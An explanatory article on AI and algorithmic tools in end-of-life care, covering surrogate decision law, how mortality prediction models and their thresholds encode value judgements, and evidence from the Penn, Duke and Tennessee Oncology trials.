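# AI decision support in end-of-life care and whose values it encodes

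## How decisions near the end of life are made, and where software enters

Hospitals use software to identify patients who may be near death, and to prompt clinicians to talk with them about their wishes or refer them to specialists in symptom relief. Researchers are also building programs that predict what a patient who can no longer speak would choose, and language models now give advice on the same decisions. All these tools enter a process in which law and medical ethics already set out who may decide for a seriously ill patient and on what grounds.

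The following case is invented but ordinary. A 74-year-old widow has had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a progressive narrowing of the airways, for fifteen years. In the spring her doctors also found lung cancer, and she started chemotherapy. In November pneumonia puts her in intensive care, sedated, with a ventilator breathing for her through a tube. Nine days later she still needs the ventilator, and the doctors turn to her daughter to help decide what to do next.

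The daughter faces several decisions at once. If her mother stays on the ventilator, she will soon need a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which a machine can breathe for her for weeks or months. If her mother's heart stops, staff will try to restart it, because her code status (the record of whether to resuscitate) contains no do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. If she comes off the ventilator, someone has to decide whether she should have more chemotherapy or go to hospice. The doctors can estimate what each option would achieve, but they cannot work out from scans how many weeks on a machine her mother would accept for a small chance of going home.

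### Who decides

If the woman were awake and thinking clearly, she would decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* records a rough consensus that physicians must defer to a patient who has the mental capacity to make the decision. Capacity is specific to the decision, and the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states to adopt, allows for a patient who cannot follow a complex medical choice but knows which relative she does not want in charge. The Utah Legislature adopted the model law through its *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025).

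When a patient lacks capacity, the next authority is her advance directive, usually a document that states her treatment wishes or names a decision-maker. *Advance Directives* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, also covers oral directives. The widow, like many Americans, left neither a written nor an oral directive, and even people who write instructions cannot foresee every situation.

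That leaves a surrogate to decide for the patient. The model act gives priority to anyone the patient has chosen informally, then to a spouse, then to an adult child or parent, with partners, siblings and others lower on the list. The daughter qualifies. If the daughter had two brothers who both disagreed with her, the doctors would follow the majority. If she had one brother and he disagreed, the doctors would have to look for other relatives of the same rank, and then turn to other state law.

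Two choices behind that list matter for software. The commissioners arranged it to match what most people would want. In surveys, Americans most often pick a spouse first and a child second. So when an individual has said nothing, the law already uses a statistical guess about people in general. The commissioners also declined to let the physician choose among the relatives, which a minority of states allow. They reasoned that a surrogate serves partly as a check on the professionals, and that a doctor who was free to choose could pick a relative who agreed with the doctor.

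The surrogate's first standard is substituted judgement, which means she should choose what the patient would have chosen rather than what she herself would prefer. In its guidance on adults who lack capacity, the AMA tells physicians to help her consider the patient's recorded preferences, views about how life should be lived, way of telling their life story, and attitudes to sickness and particular procedures. Relatives often guess wrong, but they are legally expected to try.

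The surrogate turns to the best-interests standard, choosing what is best for the patient, only if the patient's wishes are unknown and nobody can reasonably infer them. The AMA lists the pain an intervention causes, its likely benefit, the impairments it may leave, and quality of life as the patient experiences it as factors to weigh. The model act gives priority to the patient's present communications, including non-verbal ones such as a grimace during a procedure.

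The substituted judgement standard is based on respect for autonomy, and the best interests standard on beneficence, the duty to do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts and clinicians have traditionally interpreted best interests generically, asking what a "reasonable" person would want and considering general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery of function. When comfort and survival conflict, someone has to decide how a reasonable person would rank them.

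Philosophers dispute this order, mostly in cases of dementia. A woman who prized her intellect might write that nobody should prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease, but later, with the disease, enjoy gardening and music and show no wish to die. Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier wishes keep their authority, because only her earlier self could act on her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a person who still values things, such as her family, has interests that count even if she needs help acting on them. The dispute bears on any program that infers a person's wishes from past words or choices, because such a program puts earlier wishes ahead of current ones.

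Clinicians must generally carry out a patient's instructions and a surrogate's proper decisions, though the model act gives them some grounds for refusing. The AMA advises them to consult an ethics committee if a surrogate's choice is clearly not what the patient would have chosen, could not reasonably be in the patient's interest, or mainly serves someone else's interests.

### Palliative care, hospice and the conversation before either

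People often confuse palliative care with hospice, and some tools that recommend one can sound as if they recommend the other. University of Michigan Health's patient guide, *The Difference Between Hospice and Palliative Care*, describes palliative care as help with symptoms, side effects and coping while doctors also treat the illness. Hospice is for people near the end of life and aims at comfort instead of cure. The widow could have had palliative care from the day of her cancer diagnosis, alongside chemotherapy. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) cites a randomised trial in metastatic lung cancer in which patients given early palliative care had better quality of life and mood, received less aggressive treatment at the end of life, and lived longer.

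In the United States, before a patient can enter hospice, a physician must certify, based on clinical judgement, a life expectancy of six months or less if the illness runs its normal course, according to the federal regulation in the eCFR. The patient must also sign a statement choosing to have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pay for palliative care rather than curative care, according to the guide Medicare Interactive. Entering hospice therefore means giving up coverage for curative care, which a referral to palliative care does not require.

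Ideally a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about prognosis, priorities and goals, comes before either. Chua, Ritchie and Bates (2022), in *Enhancing serious illness communication using artificial intelligence*, break the work into steps: noticing that a patient is due for the talk, finding out what she understands and fears, holding the conversation, writing it down, and making the note easy for colleagues to find. They see a use for software at nearly every step, from chatbots that gather a patient's concerns before a visit to programs that search old notes for wishes she has already stated.

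The first step has attracted most of the attention because doctors are poor at estimating how long terminally ill patients will live. They usually overestimate, so conversations about end-of-life care happen late or never. An algorithm that uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of death might prompt these conversations sooner.

### How a mortality prediction model works

A mortality prediction model estimates the chance that a patient will die within a set time. To build one, developers take the records of many past patients and fix a starting point for each, such as the day of a hospital admission. They collect what the record held at that point, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier admissions, and mark whether the patient was alive or dead at a later point, say six months on. An algorithm then finds the combination of early facts that best separates the patients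 who died from those who lived. Computer scientists call this supervised learning because the training data includes the right answers.

The simplest common method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here the x's are facts about the patient and the b's are the weights, which the computer adjusts until the predicted risks fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Other methods combine many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Random forests pool the answers of many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies and found logistic regression in 47, random forests in 45, and gradient boosting in 36. Developers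 then test the model on patients whose data was not used to build it. If a hospital adopts it, the software scores current patients and acts on those whose risk exceeds a threshold.

There are several ways to score the model itself, and they can disagree. Suppose it assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die within six months. This is what two different thresholds would do:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged and die | Flagged and survive | Deaths missed | Positive predictive value |
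|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 15% | 250 | 75 | 175 | 25 | 30% |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 15% flags 25 more people who will die, but also 125 more who will not.

Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. Researchers measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the model above could only sort patients into three bands (over 30%, 15 to 30%, under 15%), its AUC would be about 0.81.

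Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. The middle band holds 150 patients, of whom 25 die, or 17%, so a well-calibrated model should have given them an average risk of about 17%. If a faulty version halved every predicted risk, a threshold of 15% would flag 100 people instead of 250. A hospital that had checked only discrimination would miss the error, because the ranking would not change and the AUC would stay at 0.81.

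Many studies report little besides the AUC. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Technologies, Applicability, and Trade-Offs of AI in Palliative Care*, found eleven studies of AI in palliative care for older adults. Eight reported the AUC, two positive predictive value and one calibration.

Records of death have two weaknesses as training data. The sickest patients often stop generating data near the end, as Mora-Delgado and colleagues point out, so gaps in the record are not random. And in intensive care, death often follows a decision. If one hospital withdraws ventilators early, a model trained on its records learns the hospital's habits along with its patients' physiology. Zaidi and colleagues ask researchers to report validation results for deaths after such withdrawals separately from those for other deaths. A prediction can also contribute to the death it predicts. If the widow's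 doctors stopped the ventilator because a score put her risk of dying at 80%, her death would count as a correct prediction.

### Six places where a value judgement can enter

To decide what a hospital should do with the number, somebody has to make at least six choices that the arithmetic above doesn't settle. Each choice favours some outcomes for patients over others.

1. What the tool predicts. Death is easy to find in a record, and need for palliative care is not. A patient in severe pain with years to live gets a low mortality score. Training on who received palliative care in the past has a different flaw, since that label records who reached the service. Mora-Delgado and colleagues recall a widely discussed US algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health need: correcting the target raised the share of Black patients it flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

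2. The threshold. It sets a price on two errors, the unneeded flag and the missed patient. The staff available to respond often matter as well. Patients would not all set the same price, yet a threshold is usually one number for everyone.

3. The action the tool recommends. The same flag could prompt a conversation, a palliative care consultation, a hospice referral or a discussion of DNR status. An extra 125 flags may be harmless, even welcome, if each leads to an unhurried talk about goals. They are harder to defend if each one leads to pressure to limit treatment.

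4. The default, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. A default order goes ahead unless someone opts out, whereas an ordinary alert has no effect until a clinician acts on it.

5. The measure of success. A hospital can count conversations, referrals, days in intensive care, money spent, or goal-concordant care, which is treatment that matches what the patient says matters to her. Fewer days in intensive care are a success for patients who did not want to be there. For the others they may be a loss.

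6. The advice when no wishes are on record. A program that must say something about the widow has to fall back on what similar people chose, or on some idea of what a reasonable person wants, or send the question back to the daughter.

The PALLI-AI checklist, which Mora-Delgado and colleagues published in September 2026, touches on all six. It has 22 items in seven groups, each with a version for researchers writing up a study and another for developers building a tool. Researchers should justify the target and state that survival or cost is not the only proxy for need. They should also say whether the tool pushes towards comfort or intervention, and justify the harm each kind of error could cause. A prognosis alone does not count as a purpose. Inferred preferences must never displace documented wishes or the human surrogate; the checklist's term for this failure is the "algorithmic surrogate".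 Success is defined by goal-concordant care, quality of life and quality of dying, not by accuracy alone.

The checklist's rule on defaults may be stricter than much of the field would like. It requires a clinician's explicit authorisation for any output that starts or withdraws an end-of-life pathway. The precedent is the Liverpool Care Pathway, a framework for care of the dying that did harm when staff applied it as a mandatory protocol, and that ended after an independent review. The caution is reasonable, but it is also a value judgement, because a busy ward will continue existing treatment until someone authorises a change, and some patients would not have wanted that.

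The item on errors has a similar problem. Developers are supposed to set thresholds so that mistakes "fail toward the patient's goals". This requires the software to have access to those goals, but the flag usually exists because nobody has asked the patient about them yet.

The checklist is an early proposal, as its authors acknowledge. Three clinicians from one national society wrote it without patients, relatives or developers, and by their own grading only 3 of the 22 items rest on direct comparative evidence. They tried it on four published studies, producing 88 ratings: 10 fully reported, 32 partly reported, 31 not reported and 15 not applicable. Where the item on self-fulfilling predictions applied, no study adequately described a safeguard against them.

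### What researchers have built and tested so far

Death is the most common prediction target, though its share depends on the studies counted. In the review by Zaidi and colleagues, 51 of 121 studies (42%) mainly predicted mortality or survival, while 25 concerned the use of health care, 20 symptoms and patient profiles, and 16 communication and clinical notes. Seven of the eleven studies of older adults that Huang and colleagues examined predicted death. Zaidi and colleagues warn that relying on mortality risk alone can leave out people with a longer prognosis who would still benefit from palliative care. Chua and colleagues had already reported the same worry in 2022, along with suggested alternatives: functional decline, worsening quality of life, the burden on carers, and psychological or spiritual distress.

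Only 21 of the 121 studies used these models prospectively or in clinical work. Ninety-two relied on existing records, and 80 went no further than building a model and testing it on data from the same source. Most of the studies, 105 in all, did not address whether the model performed equally well for different groups. A hospital that buys such a tool may therefore have no way of knowing whether it misses, for example, more Black patients than white ones.

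*Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of AI in real-world palliative care, four of them randomised trials. According to its abstract, AI beat usual care in all four trials, but the results table has no comparison with usual care for one of them, so three is the safer count. Only two of the 15 studies measured quality of life directly. In one, a trial of a pain-management app, patients using the app had less pain (a mean score of 2.99 against 4.05), but quality-of-life scores did not differ.

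The other outcomes were mostly measures of process or accuracy, such as documented conversations, ordered consultations, readmissions and AUCs. The list Peerawong and colleagues compiled does not include goal-concordant care. It is hard to measure because someone has to establish both what the patient wanted and what she got, but Mora-Delgado and colleagues call it the most important outcome in serious-illness research and cite recent work that measures it from clinical notes. A trial that counts referrals can show that software changed what clinicians did, but hardly anyone has measured whether patients like the widow got the care they would have chosen.

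The people who run these programmes also have not settled what to target or how to respond. The first aim of the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, a webinar series scheduled for October 2026, was to explore how health systems use AI to find patients for earlier palliative care and what they should "predict, target, and do once a patient is identified".

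## Death-risk predictions that prompt conversations in Penn Medicine's cancer clinics

In 2019, Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, settled on a programme that uses software to predict which patients at its cancer clinics are likely to die within 180 days and prompts their clinicians to hold a serious illness conversation. The software does not order any treatment or referral. Researchers at Penn have run two randomised trials of the programme, so more is known about its effects than about those of most similar tools.

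### How the prompt works

Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, built the model from the records of 26,525 people who visited Penn's cancer clinics in the first half of 2016, 4% of whom died within 180 days. The inputs were 559 facts about each patient, drawn from age and sex, diagnosis codes, blood tests and electrocardiograms. None of these categories covers what a patient wants. The latest level of albumin, a blood protein that often falls in serious illness, and the number of cancer codes in the record were among the best predictors. The team tested logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on 7,958 patients whose data it had held back, found AUCs between 0.86 and 0.88, and used gradient boosting in the clinic.

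The team first ran a small pilot in October 2018. They gave 15 clinicians at one community practice weekly printed lists of patients whose predicted risk of death was 30% or more, and asked which of them were suitable for a conversation about goals and end-of-life preferences. The clinicians picked 100 of the 171 patients they assessed. The average predicted risk was similar for the patients they picked (67%) and those they passed over (64%), so something other than the chance of death must have guided the clinicians' choices.

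By the time of the first trial, the software ran each Thursday morning and scored every patient with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician then got an email with the number of serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a message comparing them with colleagues. The wording of the message depended on whether the clinician had held more or fewer than eight, or ranked in the top ten. The email linked to a secure page listing up to six of the clinician's upcoming patients with the highest predicted risk, excluding anyone below 10%. The page described them as patients "who may benefit from" a conversation and showed who had held any earlier one, and when. The clinician got a text reminder on the morning of the visit unless they had ticked a box to decline it or the patient had already had a conversation in the previous two months.

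Penn Medicine's *Nudges to Increase Serious Illness Conversations* describes this as asking clinicians to "pre-commit" to the talks. The default is mild because it applies only to the reminder. If the clinician does nothing, they receive a text message and the patient's care continues as before. At Tennessee Oncology, by contrast, the default is a palliative care referral.

### What changed in the clinics

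Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested the routine in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups switch from usual care to the new routine at randomly assigned times until all have it. The trial ran from June to November 2019 and covered nine clinics, 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. The researchers combined the two smallest clinics to make eight groups. All eight continued usual care for the first four weeks, and then two groups switched every four weeks. The groups still waiting gave an idea of what would have happened without the routine.

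Usual care at Penn already encouraged clinicians to have these conversations. Every clinician in the trial had trained with a conversation guide from Ariadne Labs, a health care research organisation, at least three months earlier. For about a year, they had also received weekly emails comparing their conversation counts with their peers'. The trial therefore measured the additional effect of the patient lists, the text messages and a new version of the email.

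The share of encounters with high-risk patients in which clinicians documented a conversation more than quadrupled, from 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) before the switch to 304 of 1,999 (15.2%) after it. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). Across all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. It rose by nearly two percentage points even among patients who were not on the lists. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians had got used to thinking about prognosis.

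Even so, about 85% of encounters with high-risk patients ended without a documented conversation. Ravi Parikh, one of the programme's leaders, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that the increase was "mainly driven by a small number of physicians" who embraced the idea. Other physicians doubted that the flagged patients were at high risk. So a patient's chance of a conversation still depended heavily on her oncologist.

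Penn kept the lists and reminders as part of usual care. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) then tested two additions among 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more: a weekly comparison of clinicians with their colleagues, which usual care no longer included, and a short questionnaire sent to patients before their visit. With reminders alone, 11.2% of patients had a documented conversation within six months. Adding either the comparison or the questionnaire gave 11.5%, and adding both gave 14.1%, which was barely a statistically significant difference from reminders alone (P = 0.049). The comparison by itself apparently added little to the reminders. That fits Manz and colleagues' guess in 2020 that the opt-out reminder might be the most powerful part of the package, though their trial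 could not separate the effects of the parts.

### Treatment near the end of life

More conversations matter mainly if they lead to care that suits the patient better. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the first trial for 40 weeks, by which time it included 20,506 patients. The rate of conversations with high-risk patients held up, at 13.5% of encounters against 3.4% in the control period. The team also compared the treatment that patients received before they died (a separate analysis of the trial looked at spending):

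| Outcome among patients who died | Control | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| The same, high-risk patients only | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. That fall, from 10.4% to 7.5%, covers everyone who died, including people the algorithm had not flagged. Among the high-risk patients the programme was built for, the fall was about one percentage point and could have been due to chance (P = 0.06). Length of stay in hospice did not change significantly either.

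The chemotherapy result is also less certain than it looks. The control figure is based on 24 patients out of 231. In the raw data, the odds of late treatment were about 30% lower under the intervention. After adjustment for clinic and calendar period, the published estimate was 75% lower (odds ratio 0.25, confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57), so most of the apparent effect comes from the adjustment. The last weeks of follow-up also fell in March and April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, when no clinic remained in the control condition. The programme may well have reduced late chemotherapy, but it would take another trial to be confident about how much.

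Whether such a reduction is good depends on the patient. Manz and colleagues present it as a cut in "low-value cancer care", and treatment in the last two weeks of life often brings side effects without benefit. But doctors only know afterwards which two weeks were the last, and some patients want to keep trying. In the later Penn trial, about half of the patients sent the questionnaire answered it, and 62.1% of those who answered were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. Late chemotherapy may have been what some of them asked for.

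*Machine Learning Nudges Show Promise in Improving End of Life Care*, a summary from Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, reports that the researchers agree in principle that an algorithm should not define what outcome a patient finds desirable. But the chosen outcomes still favour less chemotherapy near death, so a patient who has a good conversation, decides on more chemotherapy and dies ten days later counts against the programme.

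A documented conversation shows that a clinician filled in a template in the patient's record, not that the patient received goal-concordant care. Neither Penn trial checked whether the care that followed matched what the patient had said. Manz and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that conversations were only "surrogates" for goal-concordant care. In the protocol for the second trial, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* (2021), Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues called the note a "proxy measure" for the conversation itself. The follow-up of the first trial did not measure quality of life, mood or distress, although the case for these conversations rests partly on earlier studies in which these outcomes improved.

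### What a 10% threshold implies

Any threshold gives two mistakes a relative weight, as the opening section explained. That weight can be calculated for Penn's programme.

Suppose a conversation brings a benefit B to a patient who will die within 180 days, and does a harm H, in distress or lost time, to a patient who will not. If p is the predicted risk of death, a prompt is worthwhile on average when

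p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives

B / H = (1 − t) / t

For a threshold of 10%, that is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A clinic that prompts at 10% is acting as though missing a conversation with a dying patient were nine times as bad as holding an unneeded one. The Penn team has used other thresholds at other stages, including one of 40% in a later test of the model's accuracy that Physician's Weekly reported, and these imply quite different prices:

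| Threshold | Where the team used it | Implied price of a missed conversation, in unneeded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Minimum for the lists in the 2019 trial | 9 |
| 30% | Printed lists in the 2018 pilot | 2.3 |
| 40% | Test of the model's accuracy | 1.5 |

The limit of six patients can raise the effective threshold above 10%. Suppose the widow from the opening section attends a busy lung cancer clinic and has a predicted risk of 20%. Her oncologist has fifteen patients above 10% that week, and the sixth highest has a risk of 35%, so the widow does not make the list. The effective threshold is then 35%, which implies that a missed conversation is less than twice as bad as an unneeded one. If her oncologist had only four patients above 10%, she would be on the list, even though her own risk and wishes would be the same.

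The limit probably kept more than a third of the encounters above the 10% minimum off the lists. In the trial, at least a quarter of all encounters had a predicted risk of 12% or more, but only 16% counted as high-risk. The median risk among high-risk patients was 34% to 36%, compared with 18% to 19% in the later trial, which enrolled patients at 10% or more with no top-six limit.

The ratio of nine also assumes that a predicted risk of 10% is accurate. In the 2019 tests, the gradient boosting model systematically underestimated the risk of death. If patients with a score of 10% actually had a 20% chance of dying, the implied ratio at that score would be four rather than nine. The meaning of a score also depends on the method. To flag the top 2% of patients, Parikh and colleagues had to set the threshold at 15% for gradient boosting, 27% for the random forest and 33% for logistic regression.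 Another hospital that used Penn's 10% threshold with a different model could flag a very different group.

A fuller calculation would include the cost of the prompt itself. Let q be the chance that a prompt produces a conversation that would not otherwise have happened, and c the cost of interrupting the clinician. The condition becomes

q × [p × B − (1 − p) × H] > c

If prompts have no downside of their own, q doesn't affect the threshold. But in the first Penn trial q was only about 0.12, or one extra documented conversation for every nine or so high-risk encounters, so even a small downside matters. If B is still nine times H and the downside of each prompt is a tenth that of an unneeded conversation, the threshold rises from 10% to about 19%.

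According to Freethink's *End-of-life AI*, which draws on reporting by the health news outlet STAT, Penn set the limit of six for roughly this reason. It wanted to avoid alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alerts when there are too many. Parikh explained that "we didn't want clinicians getting fed up" with texts and emails. The team based the pilot's 30% threshold on a consensus among the participating clinicians and an earlier analysis of a similar tool for hospital palliative care. Manz and colleagues state the 10% minimum in their methods without giving a reason for it. Members of a patient and caregiver advisory group helped refine the messages for the second trial, which kept the same 10% minimum, but clinicians and researchers decided how much weight to give a missed conversation.

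This has a reasonable defence. Manz and colleagues consider serious illness conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. If they are right, an "unneeded" conversation does a patient little harm, so H is small and the formula supports prompting for nearly everyone. Oncologists' time then limits the lists, and clinicians are well placed to judge how much time is available. But they could also ration that time by something other than the risk of death, for instance by giving priority to patients who say they would like to talk.

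### Why a better prognosis may not change decisions

The usual argument for these tools is that doctors are too optimistic and accurate predictions will correct them. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested both claims with 51 oncologists. Each oncologist read three invented cases of advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each patient would live, and said whether they would recommend advance care planning and a palliative care referral. They then saw a survival prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it came within a third of the figure from an established prognostic index, which they updated with help from lung cancer specialists.

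The predictions made the oncologists more accurate, raising the share of estimates that were close enough from 54.9% to 75.8%. A life expectancy in months helped considerably, while a statement that the patient's prognosis was good or poor compared with the doctor's other patients did almost nothing on its own. The oncologists rarely changed their recommendations with either format, revising only 1.3% of those on advance care planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care.

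Part of the explanation is that recommendations had little room to increase for the patient with the worst prognosis, for whom 98% of the oncologists already recommended advance care planning and 94% palliative care. People also tend to give textbook answers in surveys. The answers about the patient with the best prognosis are more informative. Guidelines recommended both services for her too, but before seeing a prediction, only 65% of the oncologists recommended advance care planning and 43% a palliative care referral. The doctors were already applying their own threshold, and they kept it after seeing a more accurate estimate.

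An older and much larger study, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), had already supported the same conclusion. It was conducted in American teaching hospitals in the years before 1995. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) used data from 4,301 seriously ill patients at five centres to model survival over 180 days, the same period Penn chose a quarter of a century later. According to the introduction to *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients*, the investigators then tried to improve care with a package that included prognostic information for physicians.

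*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, 1995) reported that the package did not improve care or patient outcomes, or reduce the use of hospital resources (adjusted ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12). The investigators concluded that more opportunities for doctors and patients to communicate might not be enough to change established practice, and called for "more proactive and forceful measures".

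Penn's reminders are a gentle example of such a measure. They identify which patient a clinician should talk to and on which morning, and they continue unless the clinician declines. This probably explains why Penn's doctors changed their behavior while the oncologists in the survey did not. But Penn's results on hospice, intensive care and place of death look much like those of SUPPORT.

Two studies at Duke University suggest that some of the change may be in record-keeping. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, randomised 70 hospital physicians to receive an email and a page when a patient had a high predicted risk of death, or to carry on as usual. The messages recommended having and documenting an advance care planning conversation. Among the 314 high-risk patients, the randomised physicians documented a conversation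 for 34.7% in the notified group and 19.6% in the control group.

When Ma and colleagues counted notes by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The notified physicians may have partly taken over conversations that a colleague would have held and recorded anyway. The trial was also too small to settle the matter, since its confidence interval ranges from a slight fall in the odds of a note to a doubling. This second comparison is the one that matters to the patient, because she needs somebody to ask what she wants, not necessarily a particular doctor.

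The increase was far larger on Duke's cancer ward. In *Machine Learning for Targeted Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patients*, Patel, Mara and colleagues (2024) compared 88 high-risk patients from before the introduction of email alerts with 77 from afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a documented conversation rose from 2.3% to 80.5%. Hospice referrals, changes of code status, intensive care admissions, readmissions and deaths did not differ between the groups. The study was not randomised, and with so few patients it could have missed a moderate effect on treatment.

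When the doctor in charge was a palliative care specialist, documentation rose from 4.1% to 84.6%. Talking about goals with very ill patients is part of these specialists' job, so it is hard to believe that they did so with only one patient in 25 before the emails began. More likely, they had been holding the conversations and recording them somewhere else, or not at all. Better records are useful because a doctor on the night shift can act on a patient's wish only if she can find it. But better records alone would leave treatment much as it was, which is what Patel and colleagues found.

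### Whether to tell patients

The patients in the Penn trials did not consent to take part. The university's ethics board waived consent for the first trial because the trial evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk. The board also waived consent for the second. In both trials, the predictions went to clinicians.

In ordinary practice, too, clinicians at Penn and at Stanford, which had a similar tool, almost never told patients that an AI had helped prompt the conversation, according to *An experiment in end-of-life care*, a STAT report (Robbins, 2020). Samantha Wang, a Stanford physician, said it would be "very, very devastating" for patients to hear that a computer had predicted their death within a year. Stanford did not show the probability to clinicians either. Ron Li, a leader of the project, thought the number was not accurate enough and that clinicians could not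 interpret it properly.

Hospitals had other reasons for not telling patients about the AI. Robbins and Brodwin (2020), in *Patients aren't being told about the AI systems advising their care*, found doctors and executives worried that discussing AI would use up time better spent on steps the patient could take. Doctors also stressed that they made the decisions and that the software's recommendation was just one factor. One Boston physician told STAT that disclosure could undermine trust. The reporters asked four seriously ill patients whether they would want to know if such a tool was advising their doctor. Three said no, and the fourth argued forcefully that patients should be told.

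People who favour disclosure argue from patients' right to understand their own care. The Hastings Center's *Understanding a Patient's AI Medical Journey* presents a paper from the bioethics institute which concludes that patients should know how AI is used in their care, including in triage. Penn's lists are a kind of triage because they determine which patients' doctors get a reminder. The first trial's results also weaken the claim that the software is just one factor among many. Penn introduced the prompts to change what doctors did, and conversations with high-risk patients became four times as common.

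Much of the disagreement goes away if telling patients that software prompted the conversation is treated separately from telling them their predicted risk. Wang and Li object to telling a patient that she has, say, a 35% chance of dying within six months. Their objections are good, particularly because most of the high-risk patients in the Penn trial were still alive at the end of follow-up. *Risky business*, a review of how clinicians communicate such predictions, found little guidance for doctors on doing it well. An oncologist can still say that the clinic uses software to help decide when to raise these subjects, and give the details to patients who ask. In the second Penn trial, 88.3% of the patients who answered the questionnaire wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, although the question was not about algorithms.

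The Ariadne guide that Penn and Stanford use already tells clinicians to ask the patient's permission before starting the conversation. A patient can therefore refuse to talk, but she cannot object to a score she doesn't know about, or ask why her doctor chose this visit.

Penn has shown that it can contact patients directly without causing much alarm. Of the 2,267 people assigned to receive the questionnaire in the second trial, 56 unsubscribed and eight reported concerns. This is only weak evidence of how patients would react to learning that software had scored them, because Takvorian and colleagues designed the message to present serious illness conversations as a routine part of cancer care. They sent it only to patients with a predicted risk of death of at least 10%.

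## Palliative care referral as the default at Tennessee Oncology

Penn's text messages remind oncologists to start a conversation, but nothing happens if they ignore them. Tennessee Oncology is a network of community clinics that treats an estimated 37% of the state's cancer patients. It tried a stronger approach, in which software starts a palliative care referral that goes ahead unless the oncologist stops it.

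Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues tested this default in the BE-a-PAL trial, which ran from November 2022 to December 2023 (*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, 2025). They randomly assigned seven clinics to the default and eight to usual care, with 562 patients in all. Every patient had stage III or IV lung cancer or a digestive cancer other than colorectal. For two years, doctors in both groups had been getting reports that compared their referral rates with their colleagues', and they could refer any patient at any time. As at Penn, ethics boards waived the requirement for patients' consent.

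### A points score from the record

The software does not use machine learning. It adds up points for 14 items in the patient's record, and a nurse could do the sum by hand. Suppose the widow from the opening section had attended one of these clinics in the summer with stage III lung cancer, a few weeks after an emergency visit for breathlessness. Under the rules that Parikh, Ferrell and Li (2025) set out in the supplement to *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer*, her score would be 4:

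| Item | Points | The widow |
|---|---|---|
| Bone metastases; other distant metastases | 1 each | 0 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, kidney disease, dementia, spinal cord compression | 1 each | 1 |
| Severe distress; positive depression screen; poor everyday functioning | 1 each | 0 |
| Emergency visits in the past 12 weeks | 2 per visit | 2 |
| Hospital stays in the past 12 weeks | 2 per stay | 0 |
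| Age under 40 or over 70 | 1 | 1 |

A patient with stage III cancer qualifies with 2 points, so the widow would have qualified even without the emergency visit. A patient with stage IV cancer needs only 1 point. Cancer at that stage has generally spread to distant parts of the body, which earns a point by itself, so nearly everyone with it qualifies whatever their symptoms. Staff tried to arrange a palliative care visit within two weeks for patients scoring above 8, and within four weeks for the rest.

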